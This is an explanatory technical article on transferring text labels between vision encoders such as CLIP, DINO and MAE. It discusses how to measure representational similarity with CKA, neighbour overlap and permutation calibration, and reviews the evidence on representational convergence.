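# Transferring Text Labels Between Vision Encoders on the Strength of Similar Representations

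## Vision encoders, text labels and the case for moving labels between them

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the image's embedding. The embedding can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, write an encoder as a function f that maps an image x to a vector f(x) of d real numbers. The length d varies between encoders; Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, list 2,048 for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 768 for ViT-B, a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them together.

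A single number in an embedding often means nothing to a person. The useful information is in the positions of embeddings relative to one another, which researchers measure by distance or by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles). To interpret this space, people attach text labels to it, which are words or phrases said to name a direction, a unit or a feature inside the encoder.

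Such labels are easy to produce for CLIP, an encoder trained on images with their captions. Most other encoders were trained without captions and come with few labels or none. If the two kinds of encoder arrange images in much the same way, a label that is valid in CLIP might also be valid in the other encoder after some translation. This would be useful because, as Moayeri and colleagues point out, a smaller or more specialised encoder may suit a given domain better than CLIP, and training a new CLIP-like model takes an enormous number of captioned images.

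### What each training method rewards

The supervised ResNet learns from class labels. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained theirs on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The network averages its last layer of features over the whole image to produce the embedding, and a final layer turns the embedding into 1,000 class probabilities. Training rewards a high probability for the correct class, but not telling two zebras apart. It doesn't use the word "zebra" either, because each class is represented by an index number and its name is stored in a list outside the network.

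DINO is trained without labels. Caron and colleagues run two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", on different crops of one photograph, with blur and colour changes added. The student receives every crop, including small ones that show less than half the image, while the teacher receives only the large ones. The student's weights change so that its output matches the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent the networks from giving every image the same output. Training therefore favours features that stay constant across views of one picture. These features carry a good deal of information about object class: with a small Vision Transformer, classifying an image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images gave the right ImageNet class 78.3% of the time. Two successors recur in the literature.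 *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) describes DINOv2 as DINO with a larger, curated dataset and an added masking task, and DINOv3 as a further enlargement with a technique for smoother features.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces MAE, the masked autoencoder. During training, the method hides a random 75% of an image's patches, passes the visible quarter through the encoder and has a small second network, the decoder, predict the missing pixels. The only loss is the squared pixel error on the hidden patches. After training, the researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. A large MAE reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet when they fine-tuned the whole network, but 73.5% when they froze it and trained only a linear classifier on top. Training on pixel prediction evidently leaves some of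 the information useful for classification in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs collected from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, CLIP computes all N × N cosine similarities between images and texts, and trains the encoders to raise the N similarities for true pairs and lower the other N² − N. This favours image features that help pick out the correct caption from thousands of others.

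Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, tested how much the choice of reward matters, apart from the amount of data, by training CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Linear classifiers on the two encoders did about equally well on ImageNet (65.8% and 66.4%), but CLIP was better at identifying car models (74.7% to 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% to 43.0%). The researchers also collected pairs of images that one encoder placed close together and the other far apart. The pairs CLIP placed close together tended to share an object type or a piece of written text, while DINO's tended to share a colour scheme or a visual style.

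### Why CLIP's directions have names

CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the embedding of "a photo of a zebra" serves as a zebra score. The text embedding is therefore a concept direction, meaning a direction along which images show more of some concept, and anyone can get one by typing a phrase. Radford and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier this way from class names alone. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million examples ResNet-50 was trained on.

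Text labels have limits even within CLIP. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes that CLIP ranks the names a user offers it and cannot generate a description. The text embedding for "zebra" also does not lie among the embeddings of zebra photographs. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes this separation of images and texts into largely different regions of the space as a "modality gap", and reports that shifting one onto the other to close the gap makes classification markedly worse. A text label in CLIP is good for ordering images, but it is not a typical image embedding.

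DINO and MAE have no text encoder, so they can't turn a text label into an embedding. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore built a substitute target for each class in DINO, for instance by averaging the embeddings of the class's images. That works, but it requires example images for every concept, and the name comes from whoever chose them. A supervised ResNet has names for its 1,000 output classes, but none for concepts such as "striped" or "indoors".

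"Text-free" here means without captions. Photographs can still contain written words, such as those on shop signs and book covers, and *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) finds traces of word meaning in DINOv3. Given pictures of printed words, the largest DINOv3 models share 12–14% of each word's ten nearest neighbours with text encoders, though similar spelling accounts for part of that agreement.

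### What a label can name

Most of the labels discussed so far name directions. The standard way to find a direction without a text encoder comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find one for "striped", one collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, trains a linear classifier to separate their embeddings, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Any set of images, even a random one, yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and reject concepts whose effect on the network's predictions is inconsistent. When they used a direction trained on pictures of CEOs to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes came out on top. The direction reflects what the example pictures have in common, including suits, regardless of its label.

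A label may instead name a single unit, meaning one number in the embedding or one neuron in an earlier layer. The evidence is usually the set of images that activate the unit most. Units are convenient to label because they already exist in the network, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) found that the embeddings of a unit's most activating images align much better with directions fitted to clusters of those embeddings than with the unit's own axis. Sparse features are a more recent alternative to units. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few components from a large set, and the label names one component.

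Finally, a label may name an output class. A classifier's last layer holds one weight vector per class, and the class score is the dot product of that vector with the embedding, plus a constant. The weight vector is another direction in the embedding space. Its label is better justified than the other kinds because the training data fixed it, but such labels exist only for the classes the classifier was trained on.

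### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose encoder A has a text encoder and gives two numbers per image. The first measures stripes and the second measures how animal-like the subject is. The label "striped" is the direction t = (1, 0), and an image's stripe score is its dot product with t. Encoder B has no text encoder. Its space is A's space turned anticlockwise by about 53 degrees, so an image at a in A is at b = Qa in B, where Q is the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

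| Image | Embedding in A | Embedding in B | Stripe score in B, using t unchanged | Stripe score in B, rotation undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | 0.4 | 2 |
| Brown horse | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |
| Striped shirt | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Plain shirt | (0, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |

Copying t into B fails because the plain shirt then scores higher for "striped" than the zebra does. We can fix this by rotating B's embeddings back before scoring them or, equivalently, by rotating the label forward. The rotated label, Qt = (0.6, 0.8), is the direction for "striped" in B and reproduces A's scores exactly.

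Finding Q takes no text, only the same images passed through both encoders. The usual method, orthogonal Procrustes, picks the rotation (reflections allowed) that brings the paired embeddings closest together. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show that when the two spaces differ only by a rotation, k pairs in general position determine that rotation for k-dimensional embeddings. Here the zebra and the horse would be enough to find Q, and the two shirts could be used to test it.

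A label on a unit transfers less well. The first number in A measures stripes, but the first number in B is 0.6 times stripes minus 0.8 times animal, and no number in B measures stripes alone.

Similar cases occur in practice. Gupta and colleagues observe that CLIP's training loss depends only on dot products between image and text embeddings, so rotating the whole space leaves the loss unchanged and the final orientation is arbitrary. They fitted one rotation for each pair of separately trained CLIP-type models, using only images. On photographs of pets, the rotation raised the cosine similarity between matched image embeddings from near zero to about 0.8–0.9, and it also aligned the text embeddings.

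Those models all had captions, and the case for a pure rotation is weaker for encoders without them. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealised conditions, separately trained encoders of a certain self-supervised type agree up to a rotation if training matches two observations of one scene, such as two photographs of it. *DuoJEPA* (2026) arrives at a similar hypothesis for encoders trained on the same samples. But DINO matches crops of a single photograph, which also share its viewpoint and lighting. An encoder may devote dimensions to those, and no rotation can line them up with anything in a caption. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) found that even repeated trainings of one image autoencoder differ by more than a rotation. But Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, rotated word directions from a language model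 into ImageNet classifiers trained without text, and a rotated word raised the score of its own class above almost all others. Their directions capture what changes a network's output, which is not quite the same as where its image embeddings lie. In practice the embeddings often differ in length too, so people fit a general linear map (a matrix plus an offset) instead.

### The argument for moving a label

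Laid out as premises, the case for moving a label from encoder A to encoder B is this:

1. A and B represent images similarly.
2. The similarity covers the labelled concept.
3. The mapping between A and B preserves what the label means.

Therefore the label is valid in B.

The convergence hypothesis holds that separately trained encoders grow more alike as they become more capable. It is best known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from the paper of that name by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). If it is true, premise 1 is more likely to hold for good encoders. It gives very little support to the other two premises, because it concerns overall similarity rather than the single concept that a label describes.

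Premise 2 can fail even when premise 1 holds. Liu and colleagues' CLIP and DINO models performed equally well on ImageNet but differed by 20 points on car models, so a label for a particular make of car would be much riskier to move than a label for "car". Balestriero and LeCun's theoretical analysis also suggests that agreement between two encoders is most reliable in the dominant directions of their shared structure, and that the weaker directions need not align at all. Many of the concepts that people most want to label probably correspond to these weaker directions.

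The third premise concerns the mapping itself. Moayeri and colleagues warn that a mapping may change the meaning of what it transfers, so they allow only linear maps. Gupta and colleagues have evidence that flexibility does harm. Unrestricted linear and nonlinear maps matched image embeddings more closely than a rotation did, but transferred text less well. A restricted map can still change meaning. Suppose B represents both stripes and dry grass, and every striped thing in the paired images is a zebra on the savannah. A linear map can then predict A's stripe score from B's representation of grass. The label "striped" would then be attached to grass in B, even though the map would appear to fit the paired images very well.

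### Four strengths of similarity

"Similar" in premise 1 can mean at least four things, and they support different labels.

The least demanding form of similarity is that the same information can be read out linearly: if a linear classifier finds stripes in A, another finds them in B. Any invertible linear transformation preserves this similarity, but it can change which images are nearest neighbours. In encoder A above, the zebra is equally far from the horse and the striped shirt. Stretching the animal axis tenfold leaves stripes just as readable but makes the horse the zebra's clear nearest neighbour. Stretching the stripe axis instead makes the shirt the nearest.

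Good linear readout does not guarantee that two encoders give an image the same neighbours. Researchers measure this agreement by neighbour overlap, the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that the two encoders have in common. It matters for anyone who labels an image by looking up similar ones. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) reports that DINO's neighbourhoods can differ substantially from CLIP's and describes MAE's neighbourhood structure as generally weaker.

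A stricter condition is that the distances between all pairs of images agree, whether the images are near or far apart. If the distances agree exactly, the two spaces differ only by a shift and a rotation or reflection, and every direction in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures something close to this on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the two encoders' full tables of pairwise similarities.

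The last condition is that individual features agree, so that for a given unit in A, some unit in B responds to the same images. The rotated encoder meets the first three conditions perfectly but fails this one. Murphy and Brostow recall early comparisons of separate training runs of real networks, in which single neurons rarely matched one-to-one but populations of neurons spanned shared subspaces. Some neurons do match, and Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual pattern across a range of vision models.

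Moving a label on a direction or an output class requires the first kind of similarity and a sound map. Moving a label on a unit requires the fourth kind, unless the label is first converted to a label on a direction. A high score on one kind of similarity is poor evidence for another. In the experiment with pictures of printed words, a large MAE reached a CKA of 0.54 with SigLIP 2, a caption-trained relative of CLIP, while the largest DINOv3 reached 0.48, even though the DINOv3 model had picked up some word meaning and the MAE showed none.

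## How to measure the similarity of two encoders

A CKA of 0.54, like that between the MAE and SigLIP 2, is hard to interpret alone, because two tables of random numbers can reach 0.5 if there are few enough images. Measuring similarity therefore requires both the score and the value it would take for two unrelated encoders.

### The procedure

1. Choose n images. They should come from the domain in which the label will be used, since a score describes only the images behind it.
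2. Pass the images through both encoders and store the embeddings in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image in the same order. Subtract the mean of each column.
3. Choose the layers. For label transfer this usually means the layer in each encoder that the label describes or will describe, which is often the last.
4. Compute the score.
5. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each image's embedding in X is paired with a random image's embedding in Y, and compute the score again. A few hundred repetitions show the chance level and how much it varies.

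Similarity scores can change with the number of images used to compute them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that on ImageNet, most versions of CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, or ten per class, but a version that gives weight only to very close images needed 30,000. Comparisons on about 1,000 images are nonetheless common.

### Linear CKA

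Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing encoders through the relations between images, which avoids having to match one encoder's features to the other's. For each encoder, one builds an n × n table containing the dot product of every pair of centred embeddings. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. The same number comes out of a shorter formula:

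CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The matrix XᵀY holds the dot product of every feature in the first encoder with every feature in the second, so CKA is 0 when no feature of one encoder is linearly correlated with any feature of the other. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional.

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling an encoder's space changes its table by at most a constant factor, so none of these changes affects CKA. The two encoders in the zebra example therefore have a CKA of exactly 1. Stretching some directions more than others does affect CKA. If the animal axis in encoder A is stretched tenfold, the CKA between the four pictures' original and stretched embeddings is 0.71, even though stripes are as readable as before.

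Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They prove that a score which ignores every invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations that are at least as wide as the number of images (provided the embeddings are linearly independent). Such a score would be useless for a 2,048-number embedding on 1,000 photographs. They also argue that stretching carries information, because networks trained from different random starting points tend to develop similar dominant directions. For moving labels, though, the sensitivity is a drawback, because a fitted linear map can undo a stretch. A middling CKA therefore doesn't rule out a good transfer. Duplicated or redundant features cause the same problem. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that they can alter raw linear CKA even between networks that otherwise match exactly.

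CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions along which embeddings vary most. Ding and colleagues found that deleting low-variance directions from a representation barely changed CKA, even when it made linear classifiers trained on the representation significantly less accurate. A label that depends on one of those low-variance directions could be lost with little effect on the score.

### Neighbour overlap

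Let A(i) be the set of the k images nearest to image i in the first encoder, leaving out i itself, and B(i) the corresponding set in the second. The score averages the overlap of these sets over all images:

neighbour overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Most studies find the neighbours by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance and set k to 10. The score depends only on which images are neighbours, so squaring every distance in one encoder would not change it. Two encoders can score 1 even if an image's neighbours are almost identical to it in one encoder and only slightly closer than all the other images in the other.

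Neighbour overlap also ignores everything beyond the kth neighbour. Two encoders might give every zebra photograph the same ten nearest neighbours, even if one places zebras as a group closer to horses and the other places them closer to striped shirts. The score also depends on the size of the image collection, so scores from collections of different sizes aren't directly comparable at a fixed k.

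Two other measures are common. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of images in each encoder and computes the rank correlation between the lists. It uses far pairs as well as near ones, but only the order of their distances. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after aligning the two encoders' embeddings with the Procrustes rotation used to find Q in the zebra example. It depends on the actual distances, and its basic form requires embeddings with the same number of dimensions.

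### What unrelated encoders score

Suppose that X and Y contain independent Gaussian noise, with d numbers per image. One might expect a CKA near zero. But every image resembles itself, and this is enough to produce a high score. Each diagonal entry in an encoder's table is the dot product of an embedding with itself, which is about d. The other entries average zero and have a typical size of √d. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results, the off-diagonal products largely cancel, but the n diagonal products are all positive and add up to about nd². The denominator of CKA is about nd² + n²d. The chance level is therefore

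nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

The chance level is 0.5 for encoders of width d = 1,024 on n = 1,024 images, and 0.09 with ten times as many images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for encoders of unequal width. By that formula, the chance level is 0.53 for noise with the widths of a ResNet-50 (2,048) and a ViT-B (768) on 1,024 images.

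Real embeddings usually have a lower chance level than noise of the same width because their numbers are correlated. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average score over all shuffles of n images as √(r₁r₂) / (n − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are the encoders' participation ratios. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the embeddings effectively use, and equals the squared sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Two encoders with a participation ratio of 50 would have a chance level of about 0.05 on 1,024 images, whatever the width of their embeddings. The Gaussian formula therefore shows how high the chance level can be, but the shuffled score is the one to use for a particular pair of encoders.

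The chance level of neighbour overlap is much simpler to calculate. If two encoders are unrelated, each of an image's k neighbours in one has a k in n − 1 chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the average overlap is k / (n − 1). This doesn't depend on the encoders' width. At k = 10 and n = 1,024 it is 0.0098, so an overlap of 0.10 is about ten times chance. CKA between two wide encoders may reach 0.45 by chance alone.

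### Debiased CKA

The diagonal causes this problem, so Kornblith and colleagues added a correction in an updated version of their paper. It uses an estimator from earlier statistical work that sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to match. The corrected measure, debiased CKA, averages exactly zero over shuffled pairings and can be negative.

Papers still reported uncorrected CKA, and Murphy and colleagues showed the consequences. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For functional MRI (720 pictures), uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the recordings shuffled,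 and for magnetoencephalography it was no higher. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled recordings and slightly positive for correctly paired MRI. It also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas of the brain correspond best to early network layers.

Some later work has adopted the correction. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main score and neighbour overlap as a check, because it found that adding noise to a representation raised uncorrected CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a seemingly opposite result, that irrelevant noise can suppress CKA between otherwise identical representations. The two results are compatible because heavy noise pushes uncorrected CKA towards its chance level, which lowers the score of a pair that started near 1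 and raises the score of a pair that started below chance.

### Why larger networks score higher

Debiasing corrects only one measure, whereas Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, looked for a correction that would work with any measure. They identified two ways larger networks can score higher without being more alike.

Gröger and colleagues call one of these the width confounder. With the number of images fixed, the chance level of CKA rises with the width of the embeddings, and larger models tend to have wider embeddings. Width can also inflate CKA when the encoders do share some structure. The researchers construct Gaussian embeddings with a true CKA below 1 and prove that the measured CKA still approaches 1 as the width grows. They also found the effect in real encoders. Among pairs of Vision Transformers from the same family, all run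 on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to exceed chance rose with the pair's combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

The depth confounder arises because researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 24-layer networks have 576. The highest of many chance scores is above the average chance score, and the gap tends to widen with the number of pairs. In simulations with unrelated networks, the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with two. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation.

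### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to put the shuffled data through exactly the same analysis as the real data:

1. Fix a significance level α, usually 0.05, and a number of shuffles K. They recommend at least 200.
2. Compute the score s that will be reported. If this is a maximum over layer pairs, take the maximum.
3. Shuffle the images in one encoder, using the same shuffle for all of its layers, and recompute the score, including any maximum. Do this K times.
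4. Pool the real score with the K shuffled ones and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. For K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1).
6. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative.

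For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.51 becomes 0.18, and a neighbour overlap of 0.20 with a threshold of 0.011 becomes 0.19. The raw scores differ by a factor of three, but each is a little under a fifth of the way from its threshold to perfect agreement. The two scores still measure different things. The calculation takes little compute because a shuffle only reorders existing tables. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap.

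The method assumes that the images are interchangeable, which is false for frames of one video or several photographs of one object. Gröger and colleagues advise restricting the shuffles in such cases, for instance by shuffling only within groups. For label transfer, we can also shuffle only among images of the same class, so that the shuffled scores retain whatever agreement comes from class membership. If a pair of encoders scores barely higher than that, both may distinguish zebras from other classes, but the score gives little reason to transfer a label that distinguishes one zebra photograph from another.

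### The 204 vision–language pairs

Gröger and colleagues applied their method to the comparison behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, including DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and supervised encoders, which gave 204 pairs. The vision models received 1,024 images from Wikipedia, and the language models received the captions. Embedding width ranged from about a fifth of the number of images to eight times that number, so the width confounder could have a large effect on the scores. Following Huh and colleagues, they took the highest score over all layer pairs for each pair of models. They then examined how closely each measure tracked the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

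| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened the trend in CKA and Procrustes similarity but barely changed the trend in neighbour overlap. All 204 pairs still beat chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. A version of CKA sensitive only to very short distances gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they increasingly place the same items near each other, but the distances between those neighbours don't become more similar. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

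Two replies appeared within months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two respects at once, since it covers far as well as near pairs and depends on numerical similarities. The paper applies the same calibration to a measure that spans the whole collection but ignores distances. This measure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. The trend survived, which suggests that agreement on distances is the weak point. However, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links the trees share, so the tree measure may add little to neighbour overlap at k = 1.

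Shi and colleagues mainly object to calibrating a maximum. The threshold for a maximum depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. If a model family's highest chance level grows faster than its best score, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and kept Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families they tested. The LLaMA-1 reversal is weak evidence alone because it rests on only three model sizes, but they had used the models' individual features to predict a drop before computing any scores.

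The two groups also get different results for debiased CKA. Calibration removed the trend in Gröger and colleagues' data but changed it by at most 0.06 in any of Shi and colleagues' families. Gröger and colleagues measured trends by capability across all families, while Shi and colleagues measured them by size within each family, which may explain some of the difference. It is still unclear whether CKA really rises with scale. Someone transferring a label can avoid much of this dispute, because the label belongs to a known layer and they don't need to search for the best one.

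### Outliers and shifted groups

Shuffling leaves every embedding unchanged, so it offers no protection against a few unusual images. By 2022, linear CKA had become the preferred similarity measure in machine learning, and Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, examined how easily it could give misleading results. They copy a set of n image embeddings, move one embedding in the copy, and prove what limit the CKA between original and copy approaches as that embedding moves further away. For an embedding of average length, the limit is √r / (n − 1), where r is again the participation ratio. With 10,000 images and r = 100, that is 0.001, even though 9,999 of the embeddings haven't moved.

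This is a limiting case, and in the same example the image has to move about 32 times the typical embedding length before CKA drops to 0.71. The same move would typically lower neighbour overlap by about 0.0002, since it affects only the image itself and the few others that had it as a neighbour. Scaling all embeddings to unit length, as many researchers do, limits how far an image can move.

The same theorem covers moving a whole group of images in one direction, which is a more realistic worry. One encoder might separate indoor from outdoor scenes far more widely than another. Davari and colleagues show that if a flat boundary separates two groups, pushing the groups apart can lower CKA while preserving the boundary and its margin, so a classifier for the distinction would work exactly as before. They also trained networks to have a much higher or lower CKA with little change in their outputs.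 Unusual images can also inflate the score. Earlier work traced the high CKA between late layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. Recomputing CKA without the images that have the longest centred embeddings would show whether the score depends on them.

### What to report beside a score

- The number of images, where they came from and how much the score varies between random subsets of them.
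- The layers, and whether they were fixed in advance or found by a search. After a search, include the number of layer pairs.
- Any preprocessing. In one family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that CKA rose with model size (a rank correlation of 0.70) when they clipped extreme values and scaled embeddings to unit length. With the scaling alone, the correlation was −1.00. Neighbour overlap reversed too, from 0.84 to −0.92.
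- The exact measure: uncorrected or debiased for CKA, and the value of k for neighbour overlap.
- The average and threshold of the shuffled scores, next to both the raw and the calibrated score. A p-value isn't enough. On 1,024 images, debiased CKA varies by only about 0.0014 between shuffles, so a score of 0.01 would be highly significant and still mean that the encoders have very little in common.
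- The score of a familiar pair on the same images, such as two sizes of DINOv2. Similarity has no natural scale between chance and 1, and a known pair gives readers something to judge the new one against.

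## How far vision encoders have converged

Whether vision encoders look alike depends a good deal on which encoders one compares and how many images one uses. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues predicts that capable encoders grow more alike and that they are approaching a statistical model of the world behind the data, shared even by networks trained on different types of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall.

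### Why encoders might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so broader training should push networks towards similar representations. Larger networks can express more functions, so if a best representation exists, they are more likely to come close to it. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with size, which would keep a large network from learning a complex representation that other networks don't share.

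They add a proof for an idealised world. In this world, events happen one after another, and each event produces exactly one image and one sentence that no other event produces. A contrastive learner trains by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, its embeddings f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

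Here P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of observing each one. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. Because images and sentences correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both. A model trained only on images and one trained only on sentences therefore learn the same table of dot products, up to a constant, which is the ideal case for moving a label.

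Real encoders fall short of these conditions. Of CLIP, DINO, MAE and the supervised ResNet, only CLIP has a contrastive objective, and it pairs images with captions rather than with observations from other moments in time. Captions also omit some of what an image shows, so the one-to-one correspondence does not hold.

### The test on 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on vision alone by evaluating 78 models on 19 image classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a linear classifier on the model's embeddings reached at least 80% of the best score any of the 78 achieved. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured neighbour overlap within each group, with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. The groups that solved more tasks had higher overlap.

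The mix of models limits how far this result generalizes. Sixty of the 78 are ResNets with contrastive training, spread across dozens of image datasets, many of them synthetic. Some of the disagreement among weak models may come from their unusual training images. Only 17 models are Vision Transformers, split among image classification, MAE, DINO and CLIP training. The set contains no supervised ResNet. A group average also can't show whether DINO and CLIP agree with each other.

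The choice of measure also mattered. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models trained on the same type of data, such as images or text. They switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. That is reasonable for a hypothesis about general convergence, but a linear map has to fit dissimilar images as well as similar ones.

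They also allowed several exceptions:

- Some information exists in only one modality. No caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".
- Fields such as robotics haven't shown the same convergence.
- A system built for one narrow purpose may do best with a representation that nothing else shares.
- Researchers tend to prefer similar designs and similar hardware, which could make models alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

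The last exception is serious for vision encoders. The original DINO, MAE and ResNet models were all trained on ImageNet, so some of their agreement may come from learning from the same photographs.

### Agreement between encoders and agreement with text

Much of the evidence in this debate compares a vision encoder with a language model. Moving a label from CLIP to DINO instead requires that two vision encoders represent the same images similarly, since CLIP has already connected the images to words. Similarity between image and text representations is needed only to name DINO's directions without CLIP, by matching them directly to a language model. The two kinds of similarity differ greatly in strength.

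Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, examined how neighbour overlap changes as the image collection grows. They kept 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries and searched for their neighbours in increasingly large collections. In a small collection, an image's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model might find another car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so both matches are good but belong to different images.

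| Pair | k | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and a language model | 10 | 0.135 with 1,024 images, 0.008 with 15 million |
| DINOv2 and a language model | 1 | 0.058 with 1,024 images, 0.001 with 15 million |
| Two sizes of DINOv2 | 1 | 0.35–0.45 at every collection size |
| Two sizes of one language model | 1 | 0.59–0.62 at every collection size |

An overlap of 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours out of 15 million, but the image model and the language model share almost none of their close neighbours. Replacing the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew to a million.

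The image–text score did hold steady when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the original experiments measured agreement on broad categories. They make the same criticism of Gröger and colleagues, whose measure of "local" agreement also used ten neighbours from about a thousand images.

Pairs of vision encoders overlap much more, but the headline figures overstate the overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP, the pair that matters most here. Koepke and colleagues report scores of 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs within one modality and mention DINOv2 with CLIP as an example. Their detailed results show that these numbers come from the two same-family pairs in the table. DINOv2 and CLIP overlap less than two sizes of DINOv2 do. Their overlap is fairly stable, however. Same-modality scores fell by at most half over a range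 in which image–text overlap at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold.

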